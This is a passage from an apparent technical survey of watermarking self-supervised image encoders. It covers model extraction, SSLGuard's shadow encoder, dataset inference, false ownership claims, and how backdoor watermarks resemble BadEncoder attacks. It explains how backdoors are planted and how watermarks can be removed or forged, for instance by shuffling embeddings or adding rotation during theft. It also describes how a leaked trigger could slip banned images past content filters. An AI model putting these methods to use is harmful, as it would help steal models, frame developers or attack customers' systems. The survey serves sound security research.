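On three of the four tasks, the surrogate's rate was close to the clean encoder's or below it. On house numbers, it was three times the clean encoder's. Some of the backdoor may have carried over, or the surrogate's classifier might favour the target class for unrelated reasons. A surrogate of the clean encoder would have been a better baseline, because it would show how extraction changes the rate when there is no backdoor to copy.

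The surrogate was less accurate than the marked encoder on CIFAR-10, at 76.9% compared with 86.4%. It was only two points behind on STL-10, and it was more accurate on house numbers.

This problem arises because a backdoor watermark changes only the outputs for trigger images, which an ordinary thief never requests. VLPMarker avoids it by using a secret matrix that changes every embedding a customer receives. A surrogate learns the matrix's effect along with everything else, which is why Tang and colleagues could still detect the watermark in their surrogate.

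### SSLGuard's shadow encoder

Cong and colleagues deal with extraction by simulating it while they plant the watermark. Their shadow encoder $F_s$ plays the thief. It learns to imitate the marked encoder $F_*$ on a set $D_s$ of ordinary pictures, by minimising

$$L_s = L_{\mathrm{match}}(D_s, F_*, F_s)$$

which is the same embedding-match loss that keeps the marked encoder close to the original encoder $F$. The shadow encoder gets no triggered pictures, just like a real thief's surrogate. What changes instead is the owner's key. The trigger and the decoder are trained together on

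$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{TD} = {} & L_{\mathrm{corr}}(D_v, F_*) + L_{\mathrm{corr}}(D_v, F_s) + L_{\mathrm{uncorr}}(D_v, F) \\
& + L_{\mathrm{uncorr}}(D_t, F) + L_{\mathrm{uncorr}}(D_t, F_*) + L_{\mathrm{uncorr}}(D_t, F_s)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $D_v$ is the set of triggered pictures and $D_t$ a set of ordinary ones. The two correlated losses reward the decoder for finding the secret vector in triggered pictures' embeddings from both the marked and the shadow encoder. The uncorrelated losses penalise it for finding the secret in the original encoder, or in any encoder's embeddings of ordinary pictures.

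Each training step first updates the shadow encoder to follow the latest version of the marked encoder, then updates the trigger and decoder to work on both, and finally updates the marked encoder, whose loss does not involve the shadow encoder. The trigger therefore has to adapt as both encoders change. A trigger that works only on the marked encoder leaves $L_{\mathrm{corr}}(D_v, F_s)$ high, so training keeps adjusting it until it produces a response that the shadow encoder shares.

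Cong and colleagues copied each of their three watermarked encoders in three ways and tested the surrogates with the owner's key. A watermark rate above 0.5 counts as proof of copying.

| Thief's query pictures | Surrogate | Rate, SimCLR | Rate, MoCo v2 | Rate, BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 from STL-10, same as the shadow's | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 from STL-10, same as the shadow's | ResNet-101 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
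| 50,000 others from STL-10 | ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

All nine surrogates were useful as well as detectable. For example, classifiers using the first BYOL surrogate reached 93.8% accuracy on STL-10 and 79.1% on CIFAR-10.

Without the shadow encoder, the watermark still worked on the marked encoders, but the rate fell to 0.00 for surrogates of all three. The BYOL surrogate in this test still reached 94.5% on STL-10, so the theft had succeeded even though the watermark was lost. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary embedding watermark does not survive extraction and that preparing for extraction can help.

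### How closely the tested thieves resemble the simulated one

The shadow encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on 50,000 unlabelled STL-10 pictures with a cosine loss. The first surrogate in the table had the same architecture, training pictures and loss, so that test nearly repeats the simulation. The second differed only in network depth, and the third only in which STL-10 pictures it used. All three used the cosine loss. The lowest rate, 0.90, came from the surrogate with a different architecture, which is slight evidence that the watermark weakens as the surrogate departs from the simulation.

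Cong and colleagues say they considered only the most effective attacks, but which attack is most effective depends on the task the thief wants the surrogate for. In their experiments on the unmarked BYOL encoder, a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 queries reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.9% for one trained on STL-10 queries. A thief building a product for images like those in CIFAR-10 would choose CIFAR-10 queries, and it is not known whether SSLGuard would detect the resulting surrogate. The tests also don't include StolenEncoder's Euclidean distance or Cont-Steal's contrastive loss.

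A more determined thief could use StolenEncoder's second term to try to keep the watermark out of the surrogate. That term trains the surrogate to give $A(x)$ the embedding of $x$, where the thief chooses $A$. If $A$ also pasted random patterns over part of each picture, the surrogate would learn to ignore pasted patterns, possibly including the owner's trigger. This would take no extra queries. But SSLGuard's trigger is large, so the thief's patterns would have to be large too, and hiding that much of each picture could reduce accuracy somewhat.

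SSLGuard may also detect something other than the watermark in a surrogate. Training rewards the decoder for separating the shadow encoder from the original, and these two differ in more than the watermark. The original learned from ImageNet with a self-supervised method, while the shadow learned from STL-10 by imitating another network's embeddings. The trigger and decoder could satisfy their losses partly by detecting traces of that imitation. In that case, a surrogate of the *unmarked* encoder might pass the test too.

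Stealing the unmarked encoder with the same pictures and loss, then applying the key to the surrogate, would settle this. Cong and colleagues trained surrogates of their unmarked encoders to measure the cost of theft, but they report no watermark rates for them.

### Tying the watermark to ordinary features

The *entangled watermark*, a 2020 method for ordinary classifiers, trains a classifier to represent triggered pictures and pictures of a chosen class in similar ways inside the network. Lv and colleagues explain that a thief who copies the classifier's normal behaviour should also copy the watermark, because both depend on the same features. An encoder has no class to tie the trigger to. Dziedzic and colleagues also doubt that adding a trigger to an encoder's inputs would entangle the watermark enough for a surrogate to pick it up.

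One proposed watermark uses a *private augmentation* instead of a trigger. The owner picks a way of altering pictures that normal contrastive training does not use, such as rotation. SimCLR teaches an encoder to ignore cropping and colour changes, and the owner adds a second task that teaches it to notice rotation.

The owner makes two views of every training picture, one rotated by 0 to 180 degrees and the other by 180 to 360 degrees. A small two-layer network, the augmentation predictor, predicts from a view's embedding which range its rotation came from. The owner trains the encoder and predictor together on this task and the ordinary contrastive loss. To check a suspect encoder, the owner sends it rotated pictures and gives its embeddings to the predictor. If the owner's training has not influenced the suspect, the predictor's accuracy should be about 50%, the same as guessing. The owner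 uses a t-test to check whether the accuracy is higher for the suspect than for an independently trained encoder.

The secret here is which property of the embeddings to examine and the predictor that can detect it. The encoder has no hidden response to a secret pattern, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested surrogates of SimCLR encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. In their detailed results, surrogates scored between 54.5% and 63.9% when the thief did not rotate images. Scores tended to rise with the number of queries, but not steadily. In the main tests, the $p$-values ranged from $2.6 \times 10^{-11}$ with 10,000 queries to $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ with 50,000, although the surrogates scored only 6 to 11 points above the independent encoder.

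These small $p$-values are compatible with a weak watermark, because they also depend on how many pictures the owner sends. With enough pictures, even an accidental difference in an independent encoder would become statistically significant. Because the effect is so small, the test works only if independent encoders stay very close to 50%.

The scores fit the explanation of why backdoors disappear. Outputs for upright pictures contain little evidence of how the original encoder responds to rotation, so a surrogate trained only on them learns little of that response. When the thief happened to include rotated pictures among the queries, the surrogate could learn the response from the outputs, and the score rose to as much as 78.5%. Rotation made little difference with the contrastive loss, one of the three losses used.

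### Can a thief remove the rotation watermark?

Dziedzic and colleagues thought that removing the watermark would take about as much insight and computation as training a new encoder, though they left a full study for later. StolenEncoder suggests an easier way. A thief who guessed that the secret was rotation could query only upright pictures and include rotation in $A(x)$, so that the surrogate learned to give a rotated picture the same embedding as the upright one. This would directly counteract the watermark without extra queries. It might harm tasks that depend on orientation, such as telling a 6 from a 9, but that would matter little to a thief selling an animal classifier. Even without guessing the secret, the thief could shuffle the numbers in each embedding before selling it, which would disrupt the predictor just as it disrupts SSLGuard's decoder.

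The 2026 retest by Jiang and colleagues also suggests that the rotation watermark is fragile, but it is unclear whether they tested that method. The watermark they attribute to Dziedzic's group did not survive fine-tuning or pruning. However, their discussion of this result cites a different paper by the group, on *dataset inference*. That method embeds no watermark, and recognises a copied encoder because the copy treats the owner's private training images differently from other images.

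Sha and colleagues tried dataset inference on a surrogate made with Cont-Steal and found the same weakness. One of its similarity scores, which is 1 for the original encoder, was 0.41 for the surrogate and 0.11 for an independent encoder. After fine-tuning for a downstream task, the surrogate's score fell to 0.17. A second score fell from 0.39 to zero, which was also the independent encoder's score. A surrogate starts out less similar to the owner's encoder than a direct copy does, so later training has less similarity to remove. Neither Cong's nor Dziedzic's group reports fine-tuning a surrogate for a new task before checking it for the watermark.

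### SSL-WM and ArmSSL

The two main watermarks for downstream classifiers, SSL-WM and ArmSSL, were designed for cases where the encoder's weights are stolen. Lv and colleagues do not list extraction among the attacks they tried on SSL-WM. Jiang and colleagues call protection against extraction a different line of research and do not report testing ArmSSL against it.

Both schemes would probably fail against a surrogate trained on ordinary images, because the encoder's outputs for those images don't contain the backdoor response. An owner could add a shadow encoder that imitates the watermarked one to either scheme, and adjust the trigger until it worked on both encoders. With label access, however, the trigger would have to survive two rounds of training, because the thief first trains the surrogate and then trains a classifier on top of it.

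## False accusations and forged watermarks

Verification can miss a stolen encoder, but it can also lead to a false accusation against a company that trained its own. An independently trained encoder may happen to react to the owner's trigger. A dishonest accuser may also have searched for a trigger that other people's models react to.

### Counting encoders instead of pictures

ArmSSL's t-test compares pairs of pictures on a single suspect encoder, so its $p$-values, often below $10^{-40}$, show only that this suspect reacts to the trigger. They don't measure the probability that an innocent encoder would pass verification. Sending more pictures makes the result for this suspect more certain, but doesn't show how many independent encoders also react. To estimate that probability, the owner has to test independent encoders, and each counts as one sample, however many pictures it receives.

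Jiang and colleagues tested 64 independent encoders and accused none of them. If a fraction $q$ of all independent encoders would pass verification, the probability that 64 randomly chosen ones all fail it is $(1-q)^{64}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $q$:

$$(1-q)^{64} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.046$$

The result is therefore compatible with a false-accusation rate of up to 4.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 encoders without a single false accusation, and showing that it is below 0.1% would require testing 2,995.

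A false-accusation rate of a few percent matters if the owner checks many services. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 services use the stolen encoder. At a rate of 4.6%, an owner who caught all 20 would also accuse about 45 of the 980 innocent services, so fewer than a third of the accusations would be correct.

The bound also assumes that the 64 encoders represent the ones an owner would meet in practice. Jiang and colleagues trained all of them with SimCLR, using the same architecture as the owner's encoder. They varied the training data, the training settings, both or neither. The encoders with neither changed are a useful check because they resemble the owner's as closely as independent training allows. But the sample contains no vision transformers or encoders trained with other methods.

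The owner's unmarked encoders fill part of this gap. ArmSSL uses a predefined pattern that the owner doesn't adjust to the encoder, so an unmarked encoder should react to it much as an independent one would. The study includes nine unmarked encoders, trained with four methods, and none passed. Adding them to the 64 lowers the upper bound only to 4.0%, but it makes the sample more varied.

### SSL-WM's threshold of three

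SSL-WM bases its threshold on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, rather than on a count of how many independent encoders exceed it. Lv and colleagues write that a model with an outlier index above 3 has at least a 99.7% probability of being watermarked. But the 99.7% figure is actually the probability that an unwatermarked model scores within three standard deviations of the mean. The probability that a high-scoring model is stolen also depends on how many innocent models the owner tests.

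Their own results also cast doubt on the assumption that the index is normally distributed. Of their 22 clean models, three of which were built on the language model BERT, two scored beyond three deviations. These were MoCo v2 (−3.92) and CLIP (−3.59), both on STL-10. A negative index means that the trigger made the labels more varied, so the owner would not have accused either model. But if the index followed a normal distribution and the 22 scores were independent, the chance of two or more falling beyond three deviations in either direction would be about one in 600.

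The likely cause is the small number of clean sets. The index divides by an estimate of scatter based on only eleven entropies, and an estimate from so few values is typically off by about a third. When the estimate is too low, an ordinary difference looks extreme.

The most extreme scores in this sample were negative, so they would not lead to a false accusation. Sixteen of the 22 scores were negative, and the highest was 1.22. However, the 22 models share only six encoders, and at least one clean classifier exceeded the threshold in Jiang and colleagues' retest.

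### A trigger test with many false positives

Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, studied the related problem of how a dataset's owner can tell whether someone trained an encoder on it. To compare with their own method, they built a trigger test from CTRL, a backdoor attack on self-supervised encoders. They added CTRL's trigger to a small part of CIFAR-10 before training. They then tested whether a suspect encoder's embeddings of pictures with the trigger were significantly more similar to each other than its embeddings of pictures without it.

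The table gives the test's $p$-values for encoders trained on the marked CIFAR-10 and on three unrelated datasets: house numbers, Imagenette and ImageWoof (ten dog breeds from ImageNet). A $p$-value below 0.05 counts as an accusation. VGG16 is an older network architecture, and SimSiam is a training method similar to BYOL.

| Training data | SimCLR, VGG16 | SimCLR, ResNet-18 | BYOL, VGG16 | BYOL, ResNet-18 | SimSiam, VGG16 | SimSiam, ResNet-18 |
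|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked CIFAR-10 | $10^{-317}$ | $10^{-287}$ | 0 | 0 | $10^{-19}$ | $10^{-290}$ |
| House numbers | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Imagenette | $10^{-6}$ | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.18 |
| ImageWoof | $10^{-49}$ | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.04 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.31 |

The test flagged all six encoders trained on the marked data, but it also flagged 9 of the 18 that were not. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this, because one encoder not trained on the data scored $10^{-49}$, which is stronger apparent evidence than the $10^{-19}$ from one that was.

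A trigger can make embeddings more alike without any planting, because it gives every picture something in common. Suppose the clean embeddings have length one and an average cosine of $\rho$ with each other, and the trigger adds the same vector of length $s$ to each, perpendicular to all of them. The average cosine then becomes

$$\frac{\rho + s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

A trigger raised the average cosine from 0.22 to 0.29 on the clean encoder that Feng and colleagues tested with DECREE. In this simple model, a shift of $s \approx 0.31$, less than a third of the embedding's length, produces that increase. If individual cosines had a standard deviation of 0.2, a test on 1,000 independent pairs of pictures with the trigger and 1,000 without it would put the difference almost eight standard errors above zero. The $p$-value would be below $10^{-14}$, even though the encoder has no watermark.

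These results do not mean that half of all independent encoders would fail an ArmSSL check, because ArmSSL's test subtracts an allowance for small shifts and the CTRL test does not. Xie and colleagues also built the CTRL test to compare with their own method, so they had little reason to refine it. But the table does show that an owner must measure independent encoders before setting such an allowance.

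Their own method made no false accusations in the same experiment. It takes several random crops of each picture and measures how similar their embeddings are, since contrastive training makes an encoder especially consistent on pictures it was trained on. It also measures how much the similarities between different pictures change after cropping. It compares the results for the owner's dataset with those for private pictures that the suspect encoder cannot have been trained on, then compares that gap with the gap for a reference encoder trained on other data. An encoder that is equally robust to cropping on all pictures shows no gap, so the method does not flag it.

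The perfect result is less convincing because the method multiplies positive gaps by a number that changed between experiments. It was 10,000 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.1 for Imagenette and 1 for ImageNet, and Xie and colleagues found that the best value depends on the datasets. Also, unlike an encoder watermark, the method tests whether an encoder was trained on a dataset, not whether it was copied. Jiang and colleagues point out that every encoder trained on the dataset shows the gap, including one from an honest developer who used the same public pictures.

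### Dataset inference

*Dataset inference* has the same limitation but was designed to detect stolen encoders. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) relies on traces that the owner's private training images leave in the encoder and in surrogates copied from it.

A neutral arbitrator first splits some of these pictures into two parts and passes the first part through the suspect encoder. The arbitrator then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the embeddings, which describes them as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. If $m(v)$ is the density that the model assigns to an embedding $v$, the next step is to calculate

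$$u_P = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \log m(E(x)) \qquad\qquad u_N = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \log m(E(x))$$

where $E$ is the suspect encoder, $P$ is the second part of the private pictures and $N$ is a set of new pictures of the same kind. If the encoder learned from the private pictures, the embeddings of $P$ should fit the clouds better than those of $N$. The arbitrator accuses the suspect if a t-test finds $u_P$ significantly higher than $u_N$, with a $p$-value below 0.05.

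Shuffling the numbers in the embeddings would defeat SSLGuard's decoder, but it makes little difference here because the arbitrator fits a new mixture model to each suspect encoder. For one CIFAR-10 surrogate, shuffling raised the $p$-value only from $8.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

In the main experiment, the highest $p$-value for a surrogate was 0.040. The six independent encoders had $p$-values between 0.075 and 0.62, so the threshold only narrowly separates the two groups. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the test may wrongly identify an independent encoder as stolen. They trained all six on different datasets from the owner's, which makes them easier to clear than a competitor's encoder trained on similar images.

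The evidence on that harder case conflicts. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues as showing that dataset inference often falsely accuses encoders trained independently on similar data. Xie and colleagues found no false accusations among their independently trained encoders, even though half of the CIFAR-10 group had trained on the other half of the same dataset. But the test also identified only 20% of the encoders trained on the CIFAR-10 pictures in question and 30% of those trained on the Imagenette pictures. Because it rarely gave a positive result at all, the lack of false accusations does little to rule out Shao's finding.

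The two groups also got conflicting results for encoders trained on ImageNet. Dziedzic's group obtained a $p$-value of $6.2 \times 10^{-14}$ for a public SimSiam encoder, while Xie's group obtained 0.56 for another SimSiam encoder and missed nine other ImageNet encoders. The encoders came from different sources, and the groups may have set up the mixture models differently. If the outcome depends that much on the setup, an accused company could reasonably ask the arbitrator to fix every detail before the test.

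### Forging a trigger

A thief accused of stealing an encoder may claim to be its real owner. To support that claim, the thief needs a trigger that passes verification, and anyone with the encoder's weights can search for one.

Lv and colleagues tested forgery on the watermark by Wu and colleagues, which the owner detects by counting how many labels change when the trigger is present. They used gradient descent to find a *universal adversarial patch*, a single pattern that disrupts the encoder on almost any picture. On a marked ResNet-18 encoder, the patch succeeded on 92.32% of pictures in downstream tasks, compared with an average of 89.01% for the real trigger, so a judge who trusted the higher rate would side with the forger.

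The patch works because Wu's test accepts any pattern that changes enough labels. The forger may not need a marked encoder, since adversarial patterns also disrupt ordinary ones. In AWEncoder's experiments, a much fainter perturbation changed 68% to 86% of the labels from unmarked encoders. Lv and colleagues designed a competing watermark, but a neutral test would probably find the same result because it follows directly from Wu's rule.

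Their remedy is to restrict which patterns count as triggers. The owner calculates the trigger as

$$w = \mathrm{Hash}(\mathit{info}, \mathit{key})$$

where $\mathit{info}$ identifies the owner, for example by name, and $\mathit{key}$ is a secret. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and there is no known practical way to work backwards from the string to an input. During a dispute, the owner reveals both inputs, and the judge recalculates the pattern and checks that it matches.

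A forger who optimises a patch first must then find a name and key that hash to exactly that patch, which is computationally infeasible. If the forger starts with a name and key instead, the resulting pattern is essentially random, and the encoder has not learned to react to it. The judge must require an exact match because a forger could otherwise hash a name and key, then adjust the resulting pattern slightly until the encoder reacted to it.

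However, the protection is weaker than the hash function itself, because a forger with a copy of the encoder can try keys until one produces a random pattern that passes. This would be impractical if one pattern in $10^{12}$ passed, but it might take an afternoon if one in 1,000 did. The pass rate depends on the watermark. Wu's trigger changed 54.9% of the house-number labels on an unmarked SimCLR encoder, so some random patterns might pass a lenient threshold for that watermark. SSL-WM requires many kinds of pictures to receive the same label, which a small random pattern is less likely to cause.

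The owner can use a hash function to generate the trigger for watermarks with a fixed pattern, such as Wu's, SSL-WM and ArmSSL. SSLGuard and AWEncoder learn their triggers through training, so the owner cannot replace them with the output of a hash function.

### Using decoy triggers as a control

Deriving the trigger from a hash could also help prevent false accusations, because the owner could easily produce decoys like those suggested for AWEncoder. The owner could generate 99 decoy triggers from other keys, then test the suspect encoder on the same pictures with each of the 100 triggers. If the owner chose the real key at random, an independent encoder is equally likely to react most strongly to any of the triggers, so the real one has a 1% chance of producing the strongest reaction. With 999 decoys, the chance is 0.1%.

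This calculation needs no assumption about how independent encoders behave, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice of key. It would have cleared most encoders like those the CTRL test wrongly flagged. A stolen encoder should still stand out, since on Wu's marked encoders the real trigger changed at least 80.1% of the labels and a wrong one changed at most 41.9%. With 20 pictures per trigger, which was enough for ArmSSL in one experiment, the owner would need 2,020 queries, including the clean versions.

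The result would show that the suspect's developers had used something containing the owner's secret. This is stronger evidence of copying than a small $p$-value from one trigger, but it still depends on the owner having chosen the key honestly.

### Why the owner also needs a date

A hash-derived trigger does not stop a thief from planting a second watermark. The thief can generate a valid trigger from their own name and key, then train the stolen encoder to respond to it. In SSLGuard's overwriting experiments, the old and new watermarks both passed verification, so the judge would see two correctly derived triggers that both work.

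Lv and colleagues argue that the judge could still identify the owner, who can show an encoder with only one watermark while the thief's copies contain both. This holds as long as the thief can't remove the original watermark. A thief who erased it, perhaps using a trigger recovered by DECREE, could also show an encoder with a single watermark, and the two claims would look equally good.

When a thief plants a second watermark in a stolen encoder and claims to own it, a dated registration, like the commitment in Adi's scheme, settles the dispute without comparing encoders. The owner has to register the encoder, the trigger and the key before the encoder can leak. The thief cannot plant a watermark before obtaining the encoder, so the thief's registration has to be later.

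### An accuser who prepares in advance

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; a different group from StolenEncoder's) describes a way to cheat that registration does not prevent, because the accuser's date really is earlier. The accuser registers a set of triggers before the victim's model exists, waits for someone to release a suitable model and then claims to own it.

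The attack relies on adversarial examples that *transfer*, meaning that a picture altered to fool one model often fools others trained for the same task. The accuser trains a model $F_A$ and several additional models, then alters each picture to maximise

$$L(F_A(\hat{x}), y) + \sum_{F} \beta_F \, L(F(\hat{x}), y)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the altered picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the classification loss and $\beta_F$ the weight given to each additional model $F$. A picture that fools all of these models will probably fool an unfamiliar one in the same way. The accuser registers the altered pictures with the wrong labels they produce, as if they were an ordinary secret list.

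Liu and colleagues used 100 such pictures to make false claims under several ownership schemes for classifiers, including Adi and colleagues' 2018 watermark. The table gives the results for Adi's scheme when the accuser's model and the suspect had different architectures and training data. The strict threshold is the lowest score among copies that the judge made from a watermarked model. The mixed threshold is halfway between that score and the highest score from an independent model.

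| Suspect model | Registered labels matched | Mixed threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition, face attributes | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

Rekognition is a commercial service, and the accusers knew nothing about its architecture or training data. Its result is the least decisive because the task has only two labels, but it still exceeds the strict threshold. The accuser doesn't need a good model, since a CIFAR-10 model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the mixed thresholds against a suspect with 86.3%. Creating the pictures took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics card, not counting the time to train the additional models.

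*FIT-Print* (2025) reports that the same kind of attack works on fingerprinting methods, which plant nothing in the model.

These experiments did not include encoder watermarks, but a dishonest accuser would have obvious ways to forge evidence with them. Under Wu's rule, the accuser could register a patch that disrupts many encoders. AWEncoder counts the absence of a reaction as evidence, so a perturbation too faint to have any effect would implicate almost every encoder. For SSL-WM, a patch covering most of the picture would make all the inputs look alike, so they would get the same label. For SSLGuard, the accuser could supply a decoder that outputs the secret vector for any embedding. A judge who tried these keys on a few independent encoders would immediately see that they were forged, but a transferable patch tuned to look less suspicious would be harder to catch.

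### What the judge would have to do

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any claim that would also make those models count as stolen. An accuser might still learn to pass this check by submitting many claims and studying the judge's answers, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the official procedure does not prevent false accusations based on watermarks. The proof can confirm each calculation made after the accuser has chosen the trigger, but the accuser cheats when choosing it.

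Developers could try to protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered the share of matching labels from 94.3% to 32.5% and reduced accuracy by about three points. But 32.5% is above the mixed threshold of 29.0% for Adi's scheme, so an honest developer who took this precaution could still lose an ownership dispute.

The most promising option for encoders is to let the judge choose the trigger. If the pattern is derived from a hash, the judge could fix the patch's size and position and supply a random number at registration that the owner must include in the hash. The accuser could then neither optimise the trigger nor try thousands of keys, and the decoy calculation would no longer depend on the owner's honesty. But owners would have to contact the judge before marking each encoder, even though most encoders would never be disputed.

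In these schemes, a judge has to do more than check a $p$-value. Liu's judge trains models and sets thresholds in advance. Dziedzic's arbitrator, a role the paper suggests for law enforcement, needs access to the owner's private training data and to all the encoders involved. The published error rates come from simulated disputes, in which researchers such as Lv's and Jiang's groups marked the encoders, carried out the thefts and chose the innocent suspects themselves. In a real case, the accused company could ask for the error rate on encoders that share its own encoder's architecture, training method and data. Few companies could get that rate from ArmSSL's test, which used 64 SimCLR encoders.

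## The watermark as a backdoor in customers' systems

A backdoor watermark can also harm the owner's customers. Wu and colleagues describe an owner who sells an encoder and wants to recognise leaked copies. Every copy reacts to the trigger, including those in honest customers' products, so anyone who learns the trigger can use it against those customers.

### The losses of an attack and of a watermark

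Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, planted backdoors in encoders in order to mislead the classifiers built on them. Their attacker is either the company that trained the encoder or an outsider who takes a clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for example on GitHub. The attacker chooses a task and one of its classes, then finds at least one picture $r$ of that class, the *reference picture*. With a single reference picture, the backdoored encoder $F_*$ minimises $L_0 + L_1 + L_2$, where

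$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}(F_*(x'), F_*(r))$$

$$L_1 = -\mathrm{sim}(F_*(r), F(r)) \qquad\qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}(F_*(x), F(x))$$

Here $F$ is the clean encoder, $D$ is a set of unlabelled pictures, and $x'$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added. $L_0$ moves the embeddings of triggered pictures towards that of the reference picture, $L_1$ keeps the reference picture's embedding close to its embedding under $F$, and $L_2$ does the same for ordinary pictures.

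Jia and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier for STL-10, with "truck" as the chosen class. With all three losses, the classifier labelled 99.7% of triggered pictures "truck". Without $L_1$ the figure was 59.2%, and without $L_0$ it was 9.5%, about the same as with a clean encoder. Leaving out $L_2$ cut the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 50.1% and made the attack fail, because the classifier no longer labelled the reference truck correctly.

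Wu and colleagues use the same loss, $L_2$, to preserve accuracy, and ArmSSL's reference loss differs from it only by a constant. BadEncoder's default trigger, a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the bottom-right corner, is also one of the three patterns in Wu's experiments. The schemes differ in where they map triggered pictures.

| Scheme | Where triggered pictures go | Knowledge of the downstream task |
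|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | To a reference picture from the attacker's chosen class | The task, the class and one example |
| Wu's watermark | Away from their clean versions | None |
| SSL-WM | Towards each other | None |
| ArmSSL | Away from their clean versions, towards several anchors | None |

SSL-WM is the watermark closest to BadEncoder. If every triggered embedding has a cosine similarity of at least $c$ with the reference picture's embedding, any two triggered embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least $2c^2 - 1$, which is about 0.96 for $c = 0.99$. An encoder that minimises $L_0$ therefore also comes close to minimising SSL-WM's loss, and a successful BadEncoder backdoor would probably pass SSL-WM's test for a watermark.

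The resemblance also holds when the attack fails. When Jia and colleagues used two other photographs of trucks as the reference, the attack succeeded only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time. They found that it needs at least one reference picture that the classifier recognises. The triggered pictures probably still clustered together, but in the region of some other class, which is the effect SSL-WM is designed to produce.

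An owner wants the trigger to identify a thief, while an attacker wants it to cause a particular mistake. Both train an encoder that behaves normally until the trigger appears, so no one can tell from the weights which purpose was intended.

### What the trigger does to an honest classifier

With Wu's watermark, anyone who knows the trigger can make a customer's classifier give wrong answers by pasting a small square into a picture. A traffic-sign classifier built on the watermarked SimCLR encoder was 82.4% accurate, and the trigger changed 93.4% of its labels. If both rates apply to the same pictures, accuracy on triggered signs is at most 24.2%, because a triggered sign can be labelled correctly only if its label stayed the same (6.6%) or was originally wrong (17.6%).

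An attacker can't choose which wrong answer the service gives but can predict it, because SSL-WM sends most triggered pictures to one class (more than 85% of them in the 2026 retest by Jiang and colleagues). A few test queries would show which class that is for a given service.

An attacker could then look for a victim whose system already assigns triggered images a useful class, instead of choosing the class. Suppose several companies use the same encoder to build filters that label uploaded images "allowed" or "banned". Some of these filters will probably label triggered images "allowed". Anyone with the trigger could then get most banned images past those filters.

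ArmSSL should do less damage because the owner trains the trigger's effect on a single source cluster and scatters the embeddings of triggered pictures, so an attacker can't rely on one wrong answer. But if that cluster contains dogs, a classifier for dog breeds would still be fully exposed. The trigger may also affect pictures from other clusters, since none of ArmSSL's losses prevents this. The owner could add a loss that trains the encoder to give triggered pictures from all other clusters their normal embeddings.

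A known ArmSSL trigger can also be used for a stronger attack. In their overwriting test, Jiang and colleagues attached the BadEncoder backdoor to ArmSSL's trigger. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of images from the attacked class, and the encoder still passed the ownership test. An outsider who learned the trigger could therefore republish the encoder with a malicious backdoor attached to that trigger, and the ownership test would still point to the original owner.

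### How the trigger gets out

Verification itself reveals the trigger to the suspect. Wu's test and ArmSSL both send each picture with and without the patch. For a clean picture $x$ and its triggered copy $x'$,

$$x' - x = M \circ (T - x)$$

where $T$ is the pattern and $M$ the mask, as before. The difference is zero outside the mask, and inside the mask $x'$ equals the trigger. A suspect who matches up one pair can therefore read off the patch almost completely.

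SSL-WM also builds its triggered pictures from clean ones that the owner sends separately. Even without the clean versions, the suspect would notice that the same pixels have the same values in hundreds of unrelated photographs. Lv and colleagues advise mixing triggered pictures with clean ones and using several accounts, which makes detection harder during the test but doesn't help if the service's operator stores the images and examines them later.

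Some of the suspects will be innocent, and checking them gives honest companies a pattern that works against the owner's customers.

A dispute can expose the trigger to more people. Once the owner reveals the name and key, everyone involved can recalculate a hash-derived trigger, unless the proceedings are confidential. The owner can't then remove the trigger from encoders that customers already use.

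The trigger can also leak without any action by the owner. Any customer with the weights can run DECREE, which recovered close approximations of SSL-WM's and SSLGuard's triggers.

### Watermark or sabotage?

When a customer runs DECREE on an SSL-WM encoder, the scanner finds a small pattern that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for unrelated images. It gives the same kind of result for an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, so the scan doesn't show whether the pattern is a watermark or an attack. Testing the pattern on the customer's own classifier wouldn't show this either, because the classifier puts images with the pattern in one class in both cases. If the attacker had targeted a different task, that class would look as arbitrary as it does with a watermark.

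The customer could ask the supplier, but a malicious supplier would also call the backdoor a watermark. With a hash-derived trigger, the supplier could prove that the pattern came from its name and key and wasn't designed to exploit the encoder. But BadEncoder doesn't need a specially designed pattern, so a saboteur could hash a name and key, use the result as the trigger and attach a harmful target to it.

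Owners design watermarks to survive fine-tuning, so the backdoor stays in an honest customer's fine-tuned product. A customer who found a way to remove it would also destroy the owner's evidence, and might then look like a thief.

### What hides a watermark also hides an attack

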